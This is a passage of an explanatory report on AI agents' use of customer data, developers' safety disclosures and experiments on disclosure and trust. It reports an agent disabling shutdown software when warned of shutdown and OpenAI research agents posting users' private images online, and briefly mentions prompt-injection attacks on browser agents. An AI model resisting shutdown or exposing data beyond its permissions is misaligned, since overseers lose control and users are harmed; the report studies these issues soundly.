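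300 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 12.

The published count has fallen by 70%, while the true number has fallen by 25%. If the company still assumes that it catches half of the incidents, it will estimate a total of 120 when the true total is 300.

Companies can still train on failures, since fixing them is a large part of the reason for recording them. They can keep some tests and at least one monitor out of training, and disclose which ones. After retraining, they should run those tests again and estimate the monitor's detection rate from a fresh random sample of sessions.

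Deciding how much to retest is harder when a product changes several times a day. Cursor runs automatic tests on each new version of Composer before release to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. That is sensible, but a five-hour cycle is too short for outside experts to spend 40 hours attacking each version, as FAR.AI did with ChatGPT agent. A practical rule would be to run short safety tests on every version and full ones at fixed intervals or after a major change.

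### Other people's data

A chatbot mostly receives what its user types or uploads, whereas an agent gathers material as it works. For example, the data GitHub uses from its coding assistant, Copilot, includes prompts, outputs, code snippets, filenames and the structure of a user's project, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. Code sometimes contains passwords, and a freelancer's project may belong to a client who never agreed to GitHub's terms.

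OpenAI's Atlas browser has a separate setting for training on web browsing. Even when a user turns it on, OpenAI leaves out websites that block its crawler, GPTBot. Website owners can therefore refuse, but a person whose message appears on one of their pages has no setting to change, and neither does the hotel clerk who emails the travel agent. The video service Twitch faced this problem in August 2026, when it began training Amazon's models on its users' streams. BGR's *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI* reports that Twitch's product chief, Mike Minton, could not explain what would happen to people who had opted out but appeared in someone else's stream.

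Stored training data can also leak before any model is trained on it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The agents had taken the images from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. OpenAI couldn't notify the people affected because it had already separated the images from their accounts, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). Separating data from accounts protects people if the data leaks, but it can also prevent a company from warning them.

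### What customers need to know

A useful disclosure is specific enough that a customer can act on it and an auditor can check it. The travel company could cover the main points in a few sentences.

| Subject | What the travel company might disclose |
|---|---|
| Defaults | "We train on trips booked by individuals unless they refuse. We train on trips booked through an employer only if the employer agrees." |
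| Routes | "We use transcripts, ratings and booking results to train the agent. We use flagged incidents only to train our filters." |
| Retention | "We keep trips for two years if we may train on them, and for 30 days if we may not." |
| Human review | "Our staff read about one trip in 1,000, after software has removed names and document numbers." |
| Other people's data | "We remove companions' details and hotel staff's emails before training. We found some left in 11 of the last 2,000 transcripts we checked." |
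| How to refuse | "Turn off training under Privacy. Prices and features stay the same, but we may still use flagged incidents." |
| Deletion | "If you delete a trip, we won't use it in future training. Models that have already learned from it will not change." |
| Retesting | "We repeated all our launch tests on the version of 3 March. The results are here." |

The error rate for removing other people's data matters because this data is hard to remove well. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from chats that contractors had reviewed for Meta. King and colleagues also found that only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training.

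The limit on deletion may surprise customers. A model doesn't store each trip in a separate file, and King and colleagues call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* warns that opting out doesn't undo past training. It adds that once a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

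### Terms for consumers and businesses

According to their own pages, the companies consistently distinguish between personal and business accounts. The table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and related help pages, Anthropic's 2025 announcement, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

| Product | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
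|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI may train on prompts, responses, images and files unless the user opts out. | OpenAI does not train on them by default. |
| Atlas | Chats and the pages attached to them follow the ChatGPT setting. Web browsing has its own setting. | OpenAI does not train on them. |
| Claude and Claude Code | Anthropic trains on new or resumed sessions if the setting is on and keeps the data for five years. If it is off, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. | The consumer terms do not apply to Claude for Work or to businesses that build on Anthropic's models. |
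| GitHub Copilot | GitHub trains on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. | The change does not affect Business and Enterprise plans. |

The same work can therefore fall under different rules depending on who pays for the account. If an employee uses a personal Copilot plan at work, the employer's code may be used for training, which would not happen on the company's plan. A traveller's own ChatGPT setting doesn't affect what the travel company does with her bookings. The travel company's contract may bar its model developer from training on that data, but the company could still use it to train its own model.

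King and colleagues examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of their evidence dates from May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence was a notice in its chatbot, as its written policies didn't mention the practice. Important details were often missing from the companies' main privacy policies, and the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

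Anthropic had been the exception until shortly before the study came out, training on consumers' chats only if they explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on their chats unless they opted out, and it gave existing users until 8 October to choose. After that date, they had to make a selection to keep using Claude.

Since then the use of consumers' data has spread further into agents. GitHub's change took effect on 24 April 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI's page on training listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of its services for individuals, and a later version lists ChatGPT and Codex. Some controls have become more detailed, such as Atlas's setting for web browsing, but that also gives users more to check. Even journalists' guides can be confusing. In September 2026 Engadget told American readers that they couldn't opt out of training by Meta, while Scripps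 News described a setting for opting out in Meta's Muse. Less prominent companies may disclose even less. *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character* (Chen, 2026) cites a Cybernews review of 500 AI companies in which 42% of privacy policies didn't mention training on user data and another 21% were vague. If a policy doesn't mention training, users can't tell from it whether the company trains on their data.

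### Notice and choice

Reports of OpenAI's image leak described the same permission in two ways. Khaleej Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* (2026) that the users had authorised OpenAI to use their data, while Mills wrote that they had not opted out. The main dispute about notice is whether not opting out amounts to authorisation.

King and colleagues argue that consumers rarely read privacy policies and that most never change a default setting, especially one whose effects they can't see. The label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", also makes refusal look selfish. Twitch's product chief explained why the company hadn't asked users first: "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt-in." If that is right, the number of people who leave such a setting on is very poor evidence that they trust the company with their data.

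But notice can still be useful when some readers have the power to act on it. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* responded to GitHub's announcement by reminding staff to use the university's own licences. It allows personal plans for institutional code only with training switched off and written approval. Relying on the business plans while restricting the personal ones is a fair example of calibrated trust. The Indian Express' *Meta deletes provision after experts flag ‘broad’ scraping permissions for AI training* reports that in October 2026 Meta deleted a clause from its commercial terms after legal experts warned that it would let Meta train AI on content from business customers' websites. Meta insisted that the clause had never changed how it collected data from the web, so the objections may have improved the wording of the terms more than Meta's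 data collection.

These cases show institutions and experts using disclosures, but they don't show ordinary customers trusting a company more. A company could better test those customers' consent by asking them before any training, with neither answer selected in advance and the same service either way. It could then publish how many people agreed. It would collect less data, and the people who agreed might not be typical, which matters if the agent has to work for everyone. Companies do have other sources of data. The Decoder reports that GitHub had already improved Copilot's suggestions with data from Microsoft employees, though employees may not feel free to refuse either. A consent screen for customers also doesn't cover the hotel clerk or the travelling companion, who are protected only if the company removes their data before training.

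## Counts of what agent developers publish

Most of the disclosures discussed so far come from a few unusually open companies. Someone choosing between agents also needs to know how common they are. Researchers have counted disclosures for AI agents, companies that build large models, and Chinese model releases. Each time, most of the safety information they looked for was missing. It is harder to establish why it was missing or what it would reveal.

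### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates that AI research tools had suggested. To be included, a product had to meet their definition of an agent, be open to the public, work without much set-up and suit many kinds of task. It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the programming site GitHub, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. These rules favour well-known products and exclude the many agents that businesses run for a single purpose, such as the travel company's.

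Thirty products qualified for the AI Agent Index. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each, 1,350 in total, using only public information and running no tests of their own. Each researcher covered the same fields for every agent, which kept the standard consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. Developers then had four weeks to correct the drafts. According to the index's *Further Details*, 23% responded, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The record includes nothing published after 31 December 2025.

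Eight fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks tested, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, programmes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, these fields make 240 entries, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%). They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23, and could document outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

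| Type of agent | Number | Typical role of the user | Safety entries without public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Gives an instruction, then waits for the result before giving another | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | Starts a task, with little chance to intervene | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms for building agents | 13 | Designs the agent, which may then run unattended | 69 of 104 (66%) |

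These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives older figures, in which browser agents were the least documented at 64%, followed by business platforms at 63%. The sample has only five browser agents, so the order of those two groups means little. Chat assistants are the best documented in both versions.

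The total of 135 also gives all eight fields equal weight. A developer can fill one safety field by publishing scores for what its agent can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields, and its entry under known incidents is a spying campaign that used AI. An agent with no reported incidents would apparently have a gap in that field. The counts for single fields, such as the 25 agents without internal results, are therefore more informative than the total.

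Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count depends on the definition, since elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT agent and the Google product with a dedicated card. For Claude Code, they cite a section on misuse of agents in the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers judged 13 agents to have the highest levels of autonomy, and of these, only the same four had published safety tests of the agent itself.

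Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is among the other nine. It completes tasks without asking the user for approval, so users depend heavily on whatever testing Perplexity has done. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet, no outside testing and no benchmark scores. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but no results for Comet. In 2025, outside security researchers published several successful attacks, including some that extracted data from connected services, but readers could not learn how often Comet failed.

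Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot publishes its compliance certifications and mentions that a security firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into the product, but it doesn't disclose the method or results. Breeze agents work mostly with a company's internal databases, which limits the damage they can do outside the company, and by default they need approval to act. But agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval, and a data security certificate doesn't measure how often they change the wrong record.

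### Scores for the companies that build the models

Most agents run on a model from another company, so disclosure by model developers matters too. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

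The average had been 58 in 2024, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much less companies disclosed, because only nine indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers deliberately raised the standard for several indicators. They also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of the decline was real, though. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores, and a few had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. In 2024 OpenAI described in some detail how it enforced its usage policies, but a year later its card for the o3 model contained much less about this.

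Companies published evidence of what their models could do more often than evidence of danger. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of ability. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good ability scores help sell a model, while a published risk may help someone sue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that results on responsible AI benchmarks are rare for the leading models.

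Seven indicators cover monitoring after launch, and companies met 43% of them on average. IBM met all seven, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. The indicators include whether a company pays people who report flaws, promises not to sue researchers acting in good faith, discloses serious security incidents and summarises users' feedback. None covers how much activity the company monitors or what share of failures it catches, so even IBM's perfect score wouldn't help a customer estimate the true number of incidents from the number reported.

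The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. This fits the theory that informed buyers penalise companies for not disclosing information, since a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and has reason to ask questions. But the sample is tiny, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one.

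### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results for Chinese models. According to The Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6%). For nine (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch, when it would have been most useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

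The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a main model and nine smaller versions but publishes test results only for the main model, its disclosure rate is 10%, or 100% if only main models count. Counting each version separately is defensible because a smaller version may behave differently, but it penalises companies that release many versions. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety. The total also includes 116 research models, as well as products from years when few developers anywhere published such results.

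SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less. The scores from Wan and colleagues allow a rough comparison, although they cover much more than safety. Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29, and the American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5. Different laws may explain part of any difference. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments, which California now requires.

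### Unpublished tests and weak published ones

Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured what companies disclosed, not whether they had tested their models. The difference is hard to tell from outside. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying card didn't mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concludes that the company appears not to have run any, but acknowledges that outsiders have no way to know. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* cites an anonymous claim that DeepSeek does test for dangerous abilities but doesn't mention it. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the claim can't be refuted from the published record.

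Counts of developers' own documents also miss tests by other people, whose results buyers can also use. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. In October 2026, the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of an agent powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using the same public access as any customer. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when the model was warned of a coming shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

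A published result may establish very little. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares claims about dangerous abilities from several developers' documents. OpenAI reported that its o3-mini succeeded in none of ten attempts at one task, and Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four hacking-related challenges. By the method used earlier for test bookings, no successes in ten trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, and none in four with a rate of up to 53%. The claims selected from Amazon's and Meta's documents didn't give the number of trials. A simple tally would count all four as disclosures. SemiAnalysis's definition has a similar weakness because it accepted substantive conclusions about a model's safety as well as measured results.

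An index can also reward the effort a company puts into paperwork. The seven companies that filled in Wan and colleagues' form themselves scored, on average, about twice as high as the six whose answers the researchers had to find. Part of the gap reflects real openness, but it was smaller, at 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something to the public, such as the model itself or a log of changes. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from the effort of answering questions. IBM, the highest scorer, formatted almost every answer like the examples the researchers had supplied. The risk results quoted from its report are labelled Granite 3.0, although the index was scoring Granite 3.3, so full marks for disclosure don't show that a result is current, let alone that a model is safe.

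### Safety-washing or split responsibility

Safety-washing requires a reassuring claim as well as missing evidence. Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents had public information in only one of the eight safety fields, but a company that makes no claims about safety is secretive rather than misleading. Staufer and colleagues criticise developers that have a general safety framework but publish little evidence, and the index gives a minimum for how common this is. Fifteen of the 30 agents refer to an AI safety framework and only five have published internal safety results, so at least ten have a framework but haven't published any.

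The most plausible innocent explanation is that nobody is responsible for the whole agent. Suppose the travel company builds its agent on a platform like HubSpot's, which uses another company's model. Each company can test only part of the product well.

| Company | What it can test and publish | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model responds to hidden instructions, with and without the developer's own filters | Which tools and permissions the travel company will give the agent |
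| Platform | How its templates, default approvals and filters perform | The travel company's settings, and what happens in other businesses' systems |
| Travel company | How often the finished agent makes wrong bookings or pays without approval | How the developer trained the model, and when the platform changes something |

All three could report honestly on their own parts even if no one had tested whether a hotel page can trick the finished agent into spending $900. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may take false comfort from documents that cover only the model.

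If split responsibility explains why developers publish so little, companies that control the whole product should publish more, and to some extent they do. The four agents with cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build both the models and the products. But OpenAI gives little information about the built-in protections in AgentKit, which it sells to customers for building their own agents. Because OpenAI's openness varies between its products, the type of product probably matters.

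But the explanation doesn't fit Comet. Perplexity runs the browser Comet works in, so it could test the finished product on a set of hostile web pages and publish the success rate, regardless of who made the model. The explanation doesn't fit Moonshot either, because Chinese agent developers generally run their own models. It partly fits HubSpot, which can't predict every agent its customers will build. But HubSpot could test its own templates with their default settings, and it could at least summarise what PacketLabs found.

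Some of the missing information may be public. Wan and colleagues compared their searches for six companies with those of an AI agent. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed material that they had found on an average of eight. Staufer and colleagues also used AI to check their entries, but they searched only English and Mandarin sources and received few corrections. Some of the 135 gaps are therefore likely to be mistakes, though only a great many mistakes would change the finding that most agents have no published safety results.

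Platforms such as HubSpot's treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security, perhaps because their business customers' lawyers want certificates. Providing certificates is reasonable, and it isn't deceptive unless the platform presents them as evidence of how the agent behaves.

A shortage of records is a less convincing excuse for not publishing results. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found that 11 record tool output and seven keep structured logs. Only two documented a check that requires evidence of finished work before accepting it, and one of those was a benchmark rather than a product. Many developers therefore seem to have the data for a monitoring record but may never have calculated a failure rate from it. That would be a failure to measure, which is also bad but different from hiding a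 result.

The counts therefore show that disclosure is selective and tends to favour the seller, but not that companies intend to mislead. To show intent, someone would have to compare each reassuring statement with the evidence the company had when it made the statement, and that evidence usually isn't public.

Companies could less easily use split responsibility as an excuse for missing evidence if they had to say who holds it. Wan and colleagues already award a point to a developer that lacks a piece of information but names the company that has it. The travel company could publish the results of its own 3,000 trial bookings, link to the model developer's injection tests, and state that the platform has never released results for its filters. Its customers would still not know how well the filters work, but they would know to ask the platform.

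## Experiments and opinion surveys on disclosure and trust

Developers publish little about most agents, so researchers cannot easily observe how customers would respond to more disclosure. They have instead run experiments on parts of the question, mostly with imaginary companies, seals of approval and search results. Claims of openness raised people's ratings of a company, while seals worked in some studies and not in others. People also tended to overlook bad evidence and to read too little into missing evidence. None of these experiments gave randomly chosen people a real agent's test report or monitoring record, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether publishing one would build trust.

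### Companies that describe themselves as open

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence. In February 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Singapore, recruited through Telegram groups, to grade 40 imaginary AI companies each. Five short statements described each company, and each statement had a good, a middling and a bad version. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice, which left 16,200 to analyse.

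A company with the bad version of all five statements got a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much some of the better versions added to that grade.

| Statement about the company | Added to the grade |
|---|---|
| It fully explains how its AI works | 1.82 |
| It explains this selectively | 0.87 |
| It considers the benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 |
| It follows international standards instead of its own | 0.62 |
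| Its AI copes with a variety of complex situations, not only standard ones | 0.14 |

Full explanations counted 13 times as much as the ability to handle complex situations. When participants had to choose between a company that explained itself fully and one that could handle complex situations, 80% trusted the first more.

But participants never saw an explanation. They only read a sentence saying that the company provides them, which a careless company could also write. The experiment therefore measures the response to unverified claims more than to evidence, and it suggests that safety-washing could work rather well. Participants also had only the five statements to go on, whereas real customers can consider the brand, the price and their own experience. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may value explanations they can't follow because they expect others to examine them, which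 would be a sensible reason for trust if someone does.

In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) randomly assigned 270 Americans and 275 people in China to read one of two blog posts from an imaginary company, BrightPathAI. One post described the company's training data and the known limits of its models, linked to user forums, and explained how an independent ethics board and an appeals process worked. The other praised the product in vague terms. Participants then rated the company's communication and their own readiness to use its product, both on seven-point scales. Readiness covers understanding the product, feeling able to use it and wanting to try it, so it is related to trust but distinct from it.

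The detailed post raised ratings of the company's information by about 1.6 points in both countries. Xu and Dong estimate that by improving such perceptions, it raised readiness by 0.97 points in the US and 1.56 in China. In the US, the post also directly lowered readiness by 0.31 points, perhaps because the list of limitations put some readers off, for a net gain of about 0.66. In China, the direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The net gains are more reliable than the split between direct and indirect effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the posts but not the perceptions. Someone who simply liked the company may have rated it highly on everything.

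The posts also differed in more than openness. A company with an ethics board and an appeals process is arguably better, so readers may have responded to these safeguards rather than to their disclosure. Readers also had no way to check whether either post was true. Americans rated even the vague post above the midpoint of the scale for transparency, giving it 4.54 out of 7, compared with 5.86 for the detailed one.

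### Seals and certification labels

A seal from an outside body could help customers who will never read a long report. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults, representative by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as planning a route, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal, and asked participants to rate their trust again, assuming the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

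The study had no comparison group that gave both ratings without seeing the label in between. Participants had just read about the label and could easily guess what the researchers expected, so the procedure itself may explain part of the rise in ratings. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards recruiting the sample, although the researchers report that it had no role in the design or analysis. The label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but not the AI's accuracy. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski et al. interviewed separately worried that, without accuracy figures, the label could encourage "blind trust".

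Two other studies are less encouraging. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, ran a preregistered online study (one whose plan is published before data collection) and found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, though trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compared those two words for describing AI in cars, and most of its preregistered predictions failed. The word "trustworthy" made the AI seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not affect how capable people thought it was. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), in *Psychology & Marketing*, is more favourable and concludes that certification labels increase the adoption of AI by increasing trust.

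Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe a similar disagreement about seals for online shops, where one team found no effect on trust and years later reported a strong one. This may be because a seal helps most when people are unsure about a product, and adds little when they already trust it or have firmly rejected it. The larger rise for high-stakes uses in Switzerland fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that low ratings have more room to rise. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about labels for AI models and found that the issuer's credibility was one of the main influences on their trust. For an agent company, that would make the choice of certifier at least as important as the design of the seal.

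### A mathematical proof and an imaginary inheritance

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger kind of evidence, formal verification, and measured behaviour as well as opinion. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software has some property for every possible input, which no finite number of tests can show. The software in this study was a robo-advisor, which invests people's money, and the property was that it always respects the customer's attitude to risk.

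The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to hand over to an adviser. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers. The certified software had a seal from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
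| Certified software | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified software | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the sum invested differed significantly between the three kinds of software. For the sums, the p-value was 0.54, so differences at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if assurance had no effect. Tausch and colleagues ask in their full title whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and they take the higher median as a hint that it might be. The evidence for this is thin, because given the group sizes and the spread of the answers, the proof's effect on the average investment could be anything from about −€3,000 to +€12,000. The result for stated trust is more informative, because it makes a gain of much more than 0.1 points on the five-point scale unlikely.

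The proof did make people feel better informed. They rated their understanding of the verified software at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the software with no assurance, although the study materials explained formal verification only briefly. This is slightly worrying because a customer who wrongly thinks she understands an agent may supervise it less.

Several features of the experiment could have hidden a real effect. The money was imaginary, and few people know what formal verification is. The descriptions also included caveats that few companies would put next to their seal. Participants with the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, and those with the verified adviser read that the proof did not ensure appropriate working processes.

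The researchers then told half of the participants that their investments had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that they had lost 3% a year, with an explanation that mentioned both market conditions and the adviser's strategy. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, so a result that depended partly on luck affected trust far more than a proof covering every customer. If travellers think the same way, one pleasant trip to Lisbon may improve the travel agent's reputation more than a record of 50,000 bookings.

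### Good references and bad ones

A system card full of tables and footnotes looks well supported even if the tests were poor. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, examined how much such signs of evidence affect trust. They showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI search answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording for each answer, but what accompanied it varied at random. They measured trust as the average of five ratings on a seven-point scale, such as how accurate and complete the answer seemed.

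| Added to the AI's answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| References with links | +0.09 |
| A note on how the search AI works, with its pros and cons | −0.01 (not significant) |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Colours marking which statements had support online and which did not | −0.16 |

References increased trust only slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral replaced one reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page, but the researchers found no evidence that they noticed the bad ones.

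Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they replaced only one reference per answer. A reader who tried one link out of several could easily have missed the bad one, and the experiment doesn't show how people would react if every reference were false. The narrower finding still matters for system cards, where one badly designed test among 20 good ones could be the test that covers payments.

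The note explaining how the AI works, adapted from Google's own explanation, had no effect on trust on average, whereas in the Singapore study the mere claim that a company explained its technology raised the company's grade more than anything else. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Singapore study measured trust in a company and this one measured trust in an answer. The note did raise trust among people who had never used generative AI, who were probably the least able to judge it.

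The coloured highlighting lowered trust more than references raised it. The researchers used orange for claims that they had checked and found conflicting evidence about, while participants who saw no highlighting read the same claims without a warning. Lower trust in the orange claims was justified, so the result is not a good reason for companies to hide weaknesses.

### Trusting less without relying less

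People may say they trust a product less but keep using it in the same way. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no banner, and others saw one throughout the conversation. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest also warned that this can harm relationships and well-being.

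The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by a small amount, 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. At 0.11, a randomly chosen person who saw a warning would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 53% of the time. The warnings also made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, but did not significantly change how sure people were that they had been right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

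Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection. Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's performance. The margins of error for belief include reductions of up to about 0.20, which is larger than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on both. A larger experiment could test this, and a similar one for agents should record whether people check the agent's work.

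### How people read silence

According to the unraveling argument, customers should assume the worst about a company that withholds a result. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones.

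If both players reasoned as the theory assumes, the second would take silence to mean that the number was 1. In practice, the first players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and many second players guessed too high when they saw nothing. The first players predicted those guesses accurately on average, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. The second players became more sceptical when the researchers repeatedly told them what the hidden numbers had been.

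Customers for AI agents rarely get that kind of feedback, because companies rarely release test results they have withheld. The laboratory players also knew that a number existed and that the other player had seen it. A traveller who doesn't know whether anyone has tested her agent has even less reason to be suspicious, so withholding results may hurt companies less in the real market than it would in the laboratory.

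### Hygiene grades and surgeons' report cards

Publication may also change what companies do, regardless of its effect on trust, though the evidence for this comes from older industries. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, sales became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. They argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the improvement, so the restaurants themselves must have become cleaner.

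Later evidence casts doubt on the health result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades appeared. Illness then fell in neighbouring counties too, although they had not changed their grading. This doesn't directly overturn the findings on inspection scores and sales.

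Hygiene grades also have advantages that most evidence about agents lacks. The county inspects every restaurant by the same rules, a bad grade is as visible as a good one, and customers see it just before they decide where to eat. A system card is usually voluntary, written by the seller and much harder to find. An equivalent for the travel agent would be an error rate measured by an outsider in the same way for every agent, and shown on the screen where the customer decides whether to let the agent pay.

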